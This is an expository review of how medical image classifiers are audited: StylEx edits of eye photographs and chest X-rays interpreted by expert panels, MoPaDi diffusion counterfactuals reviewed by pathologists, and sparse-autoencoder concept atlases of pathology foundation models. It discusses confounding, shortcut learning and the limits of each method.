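| Cataract (0.873) | Spokes in the lens; a dimmer reflection from the retina | Both known signs |
| Low haemoglobin (0.791) | Less prominent vessels on the white of the eye | Known sign |
| | Thicker, denser eyeliner | Probably confounded by sex and age |
| High HbA1c (0.702) | Paler eyelid margins | Possibly a new sign, through gland disease |
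| | A thinner corneal arcus (a pale ring around the cornea) | Probably a result of how the programme selects patients |
| Male sex (0.939) | More visible vessels behind the retina | Opposite to earlier research; perhaps specific to the dataset |
| Smoking (0.708) | Wider retinal veins | Known, but hard to separate from heart disease and diabetes |
| High blood pressure (0.778) | Narrower retinal arteries | Known sign |
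| Abnormal X-ray (0.969) | Enlarged left side of the heart; a wider space between the lungs | Both known signs |
| | A darker image | Probably confounded by how staff took the X-ray |
| Black race (0.961) | More conspicuous bones | New association, cause unknown |
| | Smaller upper lungs; lower collarbones | Both probably confounded |

### Cataract spokes and eyeliner

The cataract classifier was a positive control, a test where the researchers already knew what a working method should find. In one common type of cataract, cloudy spokes grow from the edge of the lens towards its centre. StylEx found a coordinate that drew these spokes, and adding them raised the cataract score. The method can therefore recover a genuine sign without being given it in advance. However, spokes are easy to see, so the result is weaker evidence that the method can find subtle signs. It also does not test for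 the opposite error, in which a generator changes something that does not affect the classifier's score. The red-dot experiment in the skin-cancer audit tested for this error.

StylEx showed that the haemoglobin classifier's predicted chance of low haemoglobin rose as the eyeliner on the upper lid became thicker and denser. Eyeliner does not affect the blood, but women wear it more often than men and are more likely to have low haemoglobin, which may explain the link. The same coordinate also raised the classifier's prediction that the patient was female, which supports this explanation.

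Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women, and 10% of the women and 4% of the men have low haemoglobin. A classifier that recognised sex perfectly and nothing else would have an AUC of about 0.62 overall, but only 0.5 among women, because it would give every woman the same score. The real classifier probably does better than this, since it also responded to the vessels on the white of the eye, which doctors associate with anaemia. But its overall AUC of 0.791 does not show how well it performs within one sex.

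The panel suggested this kind of test, using patient sex as a rough stand-in for make-up. It also asked whether the effect would persist with darker skin or lighter eyeliner, where the contrast is lower. Lang and colleagues report neither test, but they say developers would need to deal with the confounding before anyone considered using such a model. One risk is that an anaemic woman without make-up would get a lower score than she should.

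### Dark X-rays and abnormality

The study contradicts itself about how exposure affects the abnormality classifier. The abstract links a higher abnormality score to underexposed X-rays, and the discussion also refers to low exposure, but the results section links a higher score to overexposed X-rays, "i.e., darker images".

The second version is probably right. More radiation reaching the detector makes a conventional X-ray darker, which is consistent with "overexposed". Bennett and colleagues and the detailed notes in the preprint's supplement also describe darker, overexposed images. Anyone correcting the classifier should still check the direction first, by running it on X-rays that have been darkened and lightened.

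The panel's explanation was that hospitals X-ray sicker patients differently. Patients who can stand usually have a posteroanterior (PA) X-ray, in which the beam enters through the back. Patients too ill to stand often have an anteroposterior (AP) X-ray, taken in bed with a portable machine, in which the beam enters through the front. Exposure varies more in these bedside images, and the panel thought they were more likely to be overexposed and therefore darker. A classifier could learn that a dark image tends to come from a sick patient.

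A later study, *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* (Yayan, 2026), supports part of this explanation. It analysed 112,104 X-rays from ChestX-ray14, one of the two collections used to train the abnormality classifier. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of a label for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) were 3.27 times as high in AP images as in PA images. The ratio was 1.90 for infiltration, 1.66 for fluid around the lungs and 1.19 for an enlarged heart.

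Recognising the view would therefore help a classifier trained on these images. But Yayan did not measure exposure or test a classifier, so two parts of the panel's explanation remain open, namely whether the AP images are darker and whether the classifier uses darkness to recognise them. Lang and colleagues suggest training separate models for the two views. An auditor could first try darkening only PA images, which takes less work. If the score still rises, the classifier is responding to darkness even where darkness gives no information about the view.

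### Bones, collarbones and race

Making the ribs, shoulder blades and other bones stand out more raised the race classifier's predicted chance that the patient was Black. The radiologist first suggested bone density as the explanation, since denser bones look brighter and some studies have found differences in average density between racial groups. The panel accepted that density might explain the association but refused to conclude that the cause was biological. Nutrition, environment and age can all affect bones, and the dataset did not include enough information to separate their effects.

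Gichoya and colleagues had already found evidence that bone density could not be the whole explanation. They removed the bone-density information from X-rays in two collections, and their models still identified Black patients with AUCs of 0.960 and 0.945. In most cases, a ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole. The classifier in the Google study may still have used bone density, but a classifier can recognise race without it, so correcting for it would probably not stop a model from doing so.

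The change may not be about bones. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, investigated whether the information about race lies in the shades of grey instead of the anatomy. According to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), they could identify race from a count of how many pixels had each shade, with no information about shape. If a coordinate mainly increased the X-ray's contrast, a radiologist might well describe the bones as more conspicuous, because contrast is easiest to see there. To distinguish a change in the bones from a change in contrast, auditors could brighten only the bones in some X-rays and adjust the contrast of the whole image in others.

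The collarbones are the clearest case in which the researchers checked an explanation against their data. Collarbones sit higher in AP images, the view usually used for bedside X-rays. Because Black patients in the US are hospitalised at higher rates, the panel expected them to have more bedside X-rays, and so higher collarbones. The classifier had instead learned to associate higher collarbones with White patients. In this dataset, AP images made up 68.9% of Black patients' X-rays and 75.9% of White patients'. In Google's summary of the study, Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024) note that this difference is consistent with the association the classifier learned.

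The difference is real but too small to explain much of the classifier's performance. Based on the published counts, a classifier given only the view would separate Black patients from everyone else with an AUC of about 0.53. The actual classifier reached 0.961, so nearly all of its ability must come from other information.

Researchers still disagree about what that information is. Gichoya and colleagues found that models trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment could still predict race, and concluded that local differences in imaging were not responsible. Later studies attribute more of the effect to imaging. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that mitigating such differences also made models less biased towards missing disease in some groups. *RadDiff* (2026), which generates descriptions of how two sets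 of X-rays differ, compared White and Asian patients and attributed race prediction largely to non-biological factors.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) tests how much the view and other factors explain racial differences in diagnosis. It compares the false-positive rates of 117 chest X-ray models, meaning how often they flag patients who do not have the condition. Within hospitals, the rates differed significantly by race in 114 models. The difference remained in 102 models when view was also held constant, and in 88 when both view and age were, so the view explains only part of it. None of the models had a significant racial difference in AUC in these comparisons, so an audit based only on AUC would have missed the problem.

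### How reliable the panel's interpretations are

StylEx changes an image and measures the classifier's response, so it provides fairly direct evidence of what affects the score. The panel's explanations of why an attribute is useful are much less certain. Lang and colleagues present them as hypotheses and say the method cannot establish causes.

The corneal arcus attribute shows how easily experts can explain a result that isn't there. When the medical experts first saw the change in the arcus, they did not know whether it raised or lowered the HbA1c score. They reasoned that an arcus comes with age and that diabetes control probably worsens over time, so they expected a thicker arcus to raise the score, but it lowered it. Researchers who knew the dataset then pointed out that the screening programme refers patients with serious eye disease elsewhere, so the older patients who remain tend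 to be healthier. Plots of HbA1c and eye disease against age supported this. If the experts had known the direction from the start, they might have found a medical reason for it and missed the effect of the referrals.

The panel saw how the predictions changed, and the social scientists could read the clinicians' notes before writing their own, unlike in the skin-cancer audit, where annotation was blinded. Sharing this information helped the experts build on each other's knowledge, but it also let the first explanation influence the rest. The researchers say that the panel usually agreed and that they recorded alternatives when several explanations were plausible. They do not report how often the experts agreed before the discussion, so readers cannot calculate a kappa. It would have been better to collect blinded descriptions from several clinicians before holding the same discussion.

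The selection of attributes is another weakness. The experts who cut the list from 42 to 15 considered whether each change was clear, distinct from the others and realistic, for example physiologically plausible. But a shortcut does not have to be physiologically plausible, and a pattern unknown to medicine may be hard to see clearly. The 27 attributes the panel did not discuss could therefore include some of the most important for an audit. The 15 also can't show what share of a classifier's behaviour is medically sound.

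The panellists also had few examples to judge from, viewing five animated images at a time. A side effect that occurs in 20% of images would be absent from 33% of batches of five. Scoring 1,000 images shows that a coordinate often matters, but not that its name fits every image.

It is also unclear how much the social scientists added. Lang and colleagues believe that technical or clinical experts alone would probably have missed some associations. But StylEx found the eyeliner, and a medical expert suggested sex as the explanation. The social scientists' questions about skin tone and eyeliner colour refined an idea the panel already had. The social scientists seem to have contributed more to the discussion of the lung attribute. A clinician noted that chronic obstructive pulmonary disease enlarges the lungs and is more common in White patients. The panel then considered that doctors screen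 and diagnose Black patients less often, so the recorded rates may be wrong. There was no second panel of only clinicians and engineers for comparison, so the evidence for the mixed panel consists of a few such examples.

Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not deliberately recruit people with relevant personal experience, and say that it would have been prudent to include Black panellists with experience of racism. They also suggest adding patients or community members. Such panellists could help with questions such as who wears eyeliner to an eye appointment, but they would not replace tests on new data. For a task that clinicians cannot do, those tests matter more than the size of the panel. For instance, the paler eyelid margins came from the classifier with the lowest AUC of the eight. To find out whether they are a sign of high blood sugar, researchers would need to measure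 eyelid-margin colour and HbA1c in other patients.

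## Cancer pathology classifiers reviewed by pathologists

A pathologist diagnoses cancer from a thin slice of tissue on a glass slide. The laboratory stains the slice with haematoxylin, which colours cell nuclei purple, and eosin, which colours most other tissue pink. A scanner then turns the slide into a whole-slide image. This image is too large for a neural network to process in one piece, so researchers cut it into small squares called tiles.

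*Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) describes MoPaDi (Morphing histoPathology Diffusion), a tool that redraws tiles from slide images to change a classifier's output. Pathologists then recorded how the tissue in the redrawn tiles differed from the originals. The main classifier predicts microsatellite instability, a defect in a colorectal tumour's DNA. Pathologists need another test to confirm this defect, but they can suspect it from a slide, so they have some idea of what a sound classifier should respond to. This is unlike the position of ophthalmologists asked how a photograph of an eye reveals blood sugar.

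### A DNA defect with visible signs

Microsatellites are stretches of DNA in which a sequence of one to six letters repeats many times. Cells often copy the wrong number of repeats, and a repair system corrects the mistakes. If that system fails, errors accumulate and the tumour has high microsatellite instability ("MSI-high"). About 10% to 20% of non-inherited colorectal cancers are MSI-high, according to Popa, Șiancu and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer*.

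Doctors test tumours for a defect in DNA repair because it helps predict whether the tumour will respond to immunotherapy. Laboratories look for missing repair proteins or analyse the DNA itself. Every patient already has a stained slide, so a program that could rule out the defect in most patients from the slide alone would save many of these tests. *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers* (Jang, Yim and Lee, 2026) found 42 studies that tried to predict the defect from slides.

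MSI-high tumours often contain a lot of mucus, grow in solid sheets instead of forming glands, and attract many immune cells. Pathologists know these signs well, but Popa and colleagues say the signs are not specific enough for a diagnosis without a molecular test.

### Learning from one label per patient

Žigutytė and colleagues trained the classifier on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection. After exclusions, they had 588 slides from 582 patients with colorectal cancer. They divided the slides into tiles 512 pixels wide, each about a quarter of a millimetre across, so a square centimetre of tumour would fill about 1,500 tiles. Each label applies to a whole patient, and nobody knows which tiles contain the evidence for it.

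Multiple instance learning is a way to train on such labels. The classifier takes a patient's tiles as a single "bag", weights each one, and makes one prediction for the whole bag. Training adjusts the weighting and the prediction rule together to match the labels. The tiles with the most influence show where the evidence for a prediction came from. Like a saliency map, they don't show which feature mattered, because a single tile may contain glands, mucus and immune cells.

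### Redrawing a tile

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. During training, it receives real images with random noise added and learns to predict the noise. MoPaDi uses a variant called a diffusion autoencoder, which Atad (2024) had earlier used to explain medical classifiers for spinal fractures and diabetic eye disease. The variant adds an encoder that compresses each tile into an embedding z of 512 numbers, and the noise-removing network can consult this embedding:

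**Training loss** = Σₜ E[‖ε̂(xₜ, t, z) − ε‖²]

Here xₜ is the tile after t steps of added noise, ε is the noise, and ε̂ is the network's prediction of it. E is the average over tiles and random noise. When noise hides most of the tile, the network can't predict the noise well without the embedding z. Training therefore pushes the encoder to store the tile's main features in z.

To alter a tile, MoPaDi takes four steps:

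1. Compute the embedding z. Also convert the tile into a noise pattern, x_T, from which the network can reconstruct the tile's finer details.
2. Compute how the classifier's score for the target class c changes with each number in the embedding. This gradient is the direction of the edit: d = ∇_z s_c(z). The score s_c is a logit, the raw number that the classifier later converts into a probability.
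3. Move the embedding in that direction: ẑ = z + αkd. The amplitude α sets the size of the edit, and k is a constant that adjusts for the length of the embedding.
4. Redraw the tile from x_T and the new embedding ẑ.

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, 1.0 and 2.0, and the gradient for "MSI-high" were 0.6 and −0.2. Adding half the gradient would change the embedding to 1.3 and 1.9. Adding larger multiples of the gradient gives a series of tiles that the classifier scores as increasingly MSI-high.

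Žigutytė and colleagues altered the five most influential tiles on each slide. They increased the amplitude of the alteration, α, until most tiles changed class, then applied the same amplitudes to every tile. As a result, some tiles never reached the target class and others went well past it. The classifier scored each altered tile as if it were the patient's only one, so a changed prediction for one tile doesn't show that the patient's prediction would change. HIPPO, a method from *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* (2024), tests the whole slide by adding or removing patches of real tissue. It needs no image generator, but it can't separate two features that share a patch.

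In the skin-cancer audit, every classifier needed its own adversarially trained generator. MoPaDi needs only one autoencoder per dataset, and auditing a second classifier trained on the same embeddings requires only a new gradient. But Žigutytė and colleagues built all the classifiers they examined on MoPaDi's own embeddings, so a hospital could not apply MoPaDi directly to a commercial product it wanted to audit.

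The researchers therefore tested whether the edits also shifted the outputs of other models. They trained three more classifiers on embeddings from the pathology foundation models UNI2, CONCH and Virchow2, and ran them on the original and altered tiles. All three classifiers' outputs moved in the intended direction as the amplitude rose, so the edits were not merely exploiting quirks of one network. But all three had learned from the same TCGA slides as the first classifier. If MSI-high slides in that collection tended to come from hospitals with darker stains, for example, all four classifiers could have learned the same shortcut.

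### What the pathologists recorded

Three board-certified pathologists independently reviewed the edits for three tasks. Each edit was shown as a transition, a row of four or five images with the original on the left and the most altered version on the right. Raters used a preset checklist to tick the features they saw in each of these two images. The MSI task had 52 transitions, made from two tiles for each of 26 patients. Another 30 transitions changed normal bowel lining into tumour or the reverse, and a pathology trainee also reviewed these. The remaining 32 changed one type of lung cancer into another.

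In the bowel task, the edits matched textbook descriptions. As tumour became normal lining, abnormal nuclei, disorganised growth and dead tissue disappeared, and mucus-producing goblet cells appeared. In the MSI task, edits towards "MSI-high" replaced glands with solid growth and added mucus, while edits away from it did the opposite. A separate program that identifies cell types also found more immune cells in the tiles edited towards "MSI-high". Pathologists already associate these signs with the defect.

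In the lung task, edits that changed squamous cell carcinoma into adenocarcinoma added glands and mucus, as expected. Nearly all the edited tiles changed class, but some kept squamous features that would be atypical of adenocarcinoma. The classifier apparently gave those features less weight than a pathologist would, so it might misread a tumour in which they are the main clue.

The summary charts count a feature as present if at least one rater ticked it, which makes features look more common than they are. If each of three raters independently ticked a feature by mistake in 10% of images, at least one would tick it in 27% of images (1 − 0.9³), but at least two would in only 3%. The inflation affects original and altered tiles alike, so the difference between them is more reliable than either percentage.

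Žigutytė and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa for each feature, averaged over all pairs of raters. Separate kappas are better than one for the whole study because pathologists may agree on glands but not on subtle changes in nuclei. Readers can then give less weight to the features with low agreement. An average can still hide one unusual rater. Pairwise kappas of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2 have the same mean as three kappas of 0.4, but the first set suggests that two raters agree well and the third is using a different definition.

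The checklist is a bigger problem because it limited the pathologists to features that someone had already judged relevant to the task. Such a list can confirm that a classifier uses known signs, but it leaves reviewers no way to record an unexpected pattern. The dermatologists in the skin-cancer audit began with free-text descriptions, and doing the same for the first few dozen transitions would have helped here.

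The layout could also have influenced the answers, because the original was always on the left and the raters knew which tile was real. The paper describes blinding only for a separate test of realism. The dermatologists compared two generated images, but the pathologists compared a generated tile with a real one, so they may also have recorded traces of the generator, such as the incomplete membranes that Žigutytė and colleagues saw in some tiles edited towards normal bowel lining. To control for this, Žigutytė and colleagues could have replaced the original with a version that the generator had redrawn without an edit.

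Two raters described the changes for breast and liver cancers in their own words, but they saw only 16 examples per classifier. Both noted darker nuclei in five of the eight examples that turned lobular breast cancer into ductal. All the examples came from patients the classifier had classified correctly, so this part of the review provides little evidence about why the classifiers make mistakes.

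### Staining or tissue structure

Many of the altered tiles also changed colour. Laboratories use different dyes, staining times and scanners, so a classifier can learn to recognise the hospital and use that to predict the diagnosis. Žigutytė and colleagues had left the colours of the TCGA slides unstandardised to see how much staining mattered.

To find out, they made two hybrids from each pair of original and altered tiles. The stain hybrid has the original tissue structure with the altered tile's staining. The structure hybrid has the altered tile's structure with the original staining. The classifier then scored all four images.

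Let f be the MSI-high logit of each image. The total change is f(altered) − f(original), and there are two ways to get from one image to the other. Changing the staining first passes through the stain hybrid, while changing the structure first passes through the structure hybrid. The effect of staining may depend on the order, so the researchers averaged the two. This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it:

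**Staining** = ½ {[f(stain hybrid) − f(original)] + [f(altered) − f(structure hybrid)]}

**Structure** = ½ {[f(structure hybrid) − f(original)] + [f(altered) − f(stain hybrid)]}

When the two formulas are added, the hybrids cancel out and leave the total change. Suppose the four logits are as follows:

| Image | Staining | Structure | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Original | −4 |
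| Stain hybrid | Altered | Original | −3 |
| Structure hybrid | Original | Altered | 2 |
| Altered | Altered | Altered | 5 |

The total change is 9. If staining changes first, it contributes 1 and structure contributes 8. If structure changes first, it contributes 6 and staining contributes 3. The averages are 2 for staining and 7 for structure.

In the study, edits towards "MSI-high" raised the logit by a median of 8.9 across 108 patients. Structure contributed a median of 7.4 and staining 1.1, which don't add up to 8.9 because they are medians. Structure contributed more than staining in every patient. Edits in the other direction lowered the logit by a median of 7.6, with −6.6 from structure and −0.7 from staining.

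The classifier's response to these edits therefore depended mainly on tissue structure, but the staining effect was not negligible. If the competing class's score stays the same, a logit increase of 1.1 triples the odds of "MSI-high". In a quarter of patients, staining contributed 2.4 or more, which would multiply the odds by at least 11 and could easily change the result for a borderline tile.

The split depends on software that transfers staining from one tile to another, and Žigutytė and colleagues warn that this software may not separate colour from structure perfectly. For instance, nuclei could look darker because of a stronger dye or because of the tumour itself.

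The method also has a limit that better software would not remove. It divides up the effect of one particular edit, and that edit may not include the staining differences between hospitals. The method could therefore miss a classifier's strong sensitivity to those colour shifts. Researchers could measure this sensitivity by recolouring real tiles in the style of several hospitals and seeing how the scores change, much as DeGrave and colleagues did with tinted skin images.

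### Auditing a classifier with an AUC of 0.73

The MSI classifier was not very accurate, with a mean AUC of 0.73 in cross-validation on TCGA. Popa and colleagues list systems with AUCs of 0.90 to 0.98, including one that reached 0.98 in a test at several centres.

Žigutytė and colleagues also tested their slide-level classifiers on patients from other sources:

| Classifier | AUC on TCGA | External AUC | External patients | External tissue |
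|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancer: MSI-high or not | 0.73 | 0.67 | 105 | Frozen |
| Lung cancer: adenocarcinoma or squamous | 0.91 | 0.77 | 333 | Frozen |
| Breast cancer: lobular or ductal | 0.86 | 0.70 | 100 | Frozen |
| Liver cancer: hepatocellular or bile duct | 0.96 | 0.85 | 496 | Routine surgical slides |

Every AUC fell on the external collections. Three of these collections contained frozen tissue, while the classifiers had trained on tissue preserved in formalin and paraffin. Freezing distorts cells and changes how they take up dye, so these three were unusually hard tests. Their results also don't separate the effect of freezing from the effect of the new hospitals. The pathologists reviewed only edits of tiles from the original sources, so it is unknown whether the classifiers relied on the same features in frozen tissue.

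A weak classifier may still be worth auditing. Žigutytė and colleagues treat the MSI classifier mainly as a case study. In their view, edits for a strong classifier may suggest hypotheses about the disease, while edits for a weak one may mostly expose shortcuts, dependence on staining or features it has only partly learned. This seems sensible. For example, if the edits had mostly changed colour, the developers would have known to standardise the staining before collecting more slides.

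The edits showed recognised signs of microsatellite instability, although the classifier was often wrong. One explanation is that these signs, such as mucus and solid growth, also occur in tumours without the defect, so a classifier that relies on them will misjudge those tumours. The errors could also come from patterns that were not on the checklist. Comparing edits of correctly and incorrectly classified tumours might show which explanation is right.

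Recognised signs can also mislead because classifiers often learn features that merely accompany the defect they are supposed to detect, as Dawood, Branson and colleagues show in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (2026). The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology* gives the example of mutations in the BRAF gene, which often occur together with microsatellite instability. A classifier can predict the mutation by recognising the instability, and then fail when only one of the two is present. The team analysed more than 8,000 patient samples and found that accuracy fell substantially within groups of similar patients. On some tasks, the models scored just over 80%, compared with about 75% for a prediction based only on tumour grade, a measure of how abnormal the tissue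 looks that pathologists already record.

The same problem could affect the MSI classifier. Solid growth without glands is associated with the defect, but it also counts towards a high tumour grade. A pathologist who sees it in an edited tile can confirm that it is a recognised sign, but can't tell whether the classifier has learned anything beyond grade. Testing the classifier separately on high-grade and low-grade tumours would help show whether it has, and would take no more of the pathologists' time if the grades are already on record.

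### Whether altered images need to look real

Žigutytė and colleagues also tested whether experts could spot the generated tiles. Three pathologists and a trainee each judged 150 real and 150 generated tiles without being told which were which. They mistook 41.7% of the generated tiles for real ones and identified the other 58.3% correctly. All four recognised real tiles more often than generated ones, so their overall accuracy must have been above 58.3%. This is better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the generated tiles were not obviously fake.

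*Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals* (Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues, 2025) used a harder test for photographs of the retina. Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers saw three images at a time, two real and one generated by a diffusion model, and had up to 20 seconds to find the generated one. They found it in 36.3% of trials, compared with 33.3% for guessing. When an older method without a diffusion model produced the altered image, the ophthalmologists spotted it 90.4% of the time, partly because the method covered signs of disease with artificial-looking blood vessels.

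The diffusion model did worse on cross-sectional scans of the retina. When it turned a diseased scan into a healthy one, ophthalmologists identified the result in 66.7% of trials. The model filled the holes in the tissue but often left the retina at the wrong thickness.

Neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that reverse a prediction but are invisible or meaningless to people. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that such changes exploit a model's weak points instead of altering anything a person would recognise. A pathologist could not describe them, and they may never occur on a real slide. Limiting an audit's edits to realistic tissue rules out many of these changes and leaves ones that a pathologist can describe.

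Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) reply in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* that clinical plausibility is "not a prerequisite for model auditing". An auditor wants to know what the classifier responds to, so the audit should reveal if a medically meaningless change switches its output from "healthy" to "diseased". They also object that using a generator means explaining one black box with another. When a gland appears in an edited tile, it may be there because the classifier responds to glands, or because the generator added it to match what is common in that kind of tissue. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) similarly warns that diffusion methods focused on realism often give unfaithful explanations.

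The retinal study provides some evidence for this concern. When its diffusion model followed the gradient of the ordinary classifier, the signs of disease it added to images of healthy eyes were hardly noticeable. To get convincing signs, Ilanchezian and colleagues mixed in the gradient of a second classifier trained to resist adversarial changes. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the healthy and diseased groups) was 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary classifier. The convincing images therefore partly show what the second classifier responds to.

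Ilanchezian and colleagues also asked five ophthalmologists to grade 20 real and 20 generated photographs for disease. The ophthalmologists were right about 81% of the real images and 78% of the generated ones. All 20 generated images had already fooled more than five people in the realism test, so they were not a random sample. An audit also needs more than this kind of agreement. If a classifier relied on a camera logo, an edit that faithfully reflected its behaviour might add a logo to a photograph of a healthy eye, and the ophthalmologists would rightly still call the eye healthy. Their grades would then count against the edit, although it had exposed the shortcut. The test is better suited to the study's main proposed uses, educating patients and training doctors.

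Kelly and colleagues alter images without using a generator. For an image that the classifier labels healthy, their program finds the most similar one that the classifier labels diseased. A second tool covers parts of the diseased image to find a minimal set of pixels that is enough to produce the diagnosis. The program then selects a small patch of the healthy image and shifts its pixel values step by step towards those of the minimal set. If the prediction doesn't change, the program tries a larger patch.

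They compared their method with MoPaDi on 560 brain scans and 277 images of skin lesions. On the brain scans, their method changed the prediction for 85% of images while keeping them close to the originals, as measured by LPIPS. MoPaDi also changed predictions, but its images were much further from the originals, and some no longer seemed to show the same patient's tissue.

This comparison favours the new method in some ways. It rewards closeness to the original image, which the new method was designed to achieve. MoPaDi ran with its default settings, and the skin collection had only 1,250 images, whereas one of the collections MoPaDi's developers used had 100,000 tiles. When larger changes were allowed on the skin images, MoPaDi succeeded more often than the new method. Kelly and colleagues have not yet asked clinicians whether their images are useful. A patch of shifted pixel values may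 be easy to interpret in a brain scan, where a tumour can appear as a bright area, but it would probably be harder to interpret on a pathology slide, where much of the evidence is in how cells are arranged.

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, take a position between the two. They prefer a crude image that correctly shows what the classifier uses to a polished one that doesn't, but they still want the change to be plausible. They also point out that realism doesn't fully prevent adversarial examples, because a classifier's score can jump for no good reason even among realistic images, and a search for the smallest edit tends to find such jumps. Their method searches with a smoothed copy of the classifier and produces several different edits for each image, so that one striking change doesn't hide the others.

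In an audit that depends on experts, the experts must be able to name what an edit changed, but the edited image doesn't have to pass as real. Realism tests therefore measure the wrong thing. A better test would use a classifier whose flaw is already known. Researchers could add an artificial mark to most of the MSI-high slides, train a classifier on them, and check which methods reveal that it relies on the mark. The red-dot experiment in the skin-cancer audit covered only the opposite case, a mark that the classifier did not use. Tissue folds, air bubbles or scanner noise could serve as the mark, and Žigutytė and colleagues did not systematically test how MoPaDi handles them.

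## Pathology foundation models broken into named concepts

Developers of pathology tools typically run each image tile through a foundation model that someone else has trained, then train a small classifier on the embeddings. A hospital's tumour detector, mutation test and survival estimates could all use the same foundation model. A flaw in the embeddings can affect all three, and an audit of the tumour detector alone might miss the effect on the other two.

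At least one such flaw is common. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten public foundation models, and the embeddings of all ten strongly reflected the medical centre a slide came from. The centre was easier to predict from the embeddings than the cancer type was. Classifiers built on them tended to confuse a cancer with other cancers from the same centre. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) adds that whole-slide classifiers lose accuracy as the correlation between centre and diagnosis increases.

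The earlier audits altered an image until a classifier's prediction changed. A foundation model outputs embeddings rather than a diagnosis, so there is no prediction to change. An auditor first needs a list of what the embeddings encode, which a sparse autoencoder can produce.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single number in an embedding usually mixes several visual features. For example, it might rise both with mucus and with crowded nuclei. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the embedding using a much larger dictionary of features, only a few of which can be active for any one image.

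Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, used one to build PICASSO, an atlas of visual concepts in cancer tissue. The senior authors include Su-In Lee, who also led the skin-cancer audit. Leaving out constant terms, PICASSO's autoencoder has two parts:

**Encoder:** c = TopK(W_E z)

**Decoder:** ẑ = W_D c

Here z is an embedding of 1,280 numbers from the foundation model Virchow2. The matrix W_E turns it into 40,960 numbers, one for each feature in the dictionary. TopK keeps the 30 largest and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_D is a direction in the embedding space, and the decoder adds up the 30 active directions, each multiplied by its activation. Training adjusts both matrices to make the rebuilt embedding ẑ as close as possible to the original:

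**Loss** = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖ẑᵢ − zᵢ‖²

No one specifies which features the autoencoder should find. It can use only 30 per image, so it lowers the loss most by learning patterns that recur across many images.

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, (5, 2.5), and the dictionary has four directions: (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). If the encoder uses the same directions, it takes the dot product of each with the embedding and gets 5, 2.5, 5.5 and −1. If only one feature can be active, it keeps the largest, 5.5. The decoder returns 5.5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4.4, 3.3), which leaves a squared error of 0.6² + 0.8² = 1.

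If the images that activate this feature most strongly all show lymphocytes, a type of immune cell, a pathologist can name the feature "lymphocytes". Raising its activation from 5.5 to 8 changes the embedding to (6.4, 4.8). If the name is right, the new embedding should represent similar tissue with more lymphocytes.

### Drawing and naming the concepts

Kim and colleagues trained PICASSO on more than 120 million tissue patches, each about an eighth of a millimetre wide, from slides of 32 types of cancer in the TCGA collection. About 10,000 of the 40,960 features were active in more than 0.1% of patches, and the researchers call these the atlas's concepts. With 30 features active at a time, PICASSO explained over 80% of the variance in the embeddings, more than two older methods did with the same number of components.

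To show what a concept means, the researchers trained Emb2Img, a diffusion model that draws a patch of tissue from an embedding. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute a patch's embedding and its active concepts.
2. Raise the activation of one concept and leave the others alone.
3. Use the decoder to turn the activations back into an embedding.
4. Draw the new embedding with Emb2Img, then repeat with higher activations.

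For the lymphocyte concept, the resulting images show more and more lymphocytes.

The autoencoder took 14 hours to train on one graphics card, and Emb2Img took about six days on four cards. PICASSO can work with any classifier built on Virchow2 embeddings, but another foundation model would need its own dictionary.

Two board-certified pathologists named the concepts. For each concept, they first looked at the patches that activated it most strongly and described the dominant pattern in standard terms. For subtler concepts, they also studied the Emb2Img sequences. Kim and colleagues write that the pathologists confirmed that the concepts were recognisable and clinically meaningful.

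The paper gives no numbers to support this. It does not report how many concepts the pathologists reviewed, how many they could not name or how often they agreed, and it describes no blinding. The named examples are plausible, but they can't show what proportion of 10,000 concepts has a clear meaning.

At one minute each, reviewing all the concepts would take each pathologist 167 hours. This is one reason to name concepts automatically, as Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) do in *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*, though experts still need to validate the results.

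### Do the features have a single meaning?

*Histoscope* (Hossain, Bell and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the numbers missing from the PICASSO paper, though for a different autoencoder, trained on embeddings of colorectal tissue from the foundation model UNI. The released version, *Histoscope UNI/SPIDER TopK SAE*, has a dictionary of 49,152 features and keeps 250 active per patch. Two blinded pathologists judged whether panels of images for individual features showed one pattern or several. They judged that 82% of the panels showed one pattern.

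The Histoscope software also labelled features automatically, based on how selective each one was for a single diagnostic class. The pathologists often disagreed with its "mixed" label:

| Automatic label | Pathologists saw a single meaning | Pathologists did not |
|---|---|---|
| Single meaning | 50 | 0 |
| Mixed | 32 | 6 |

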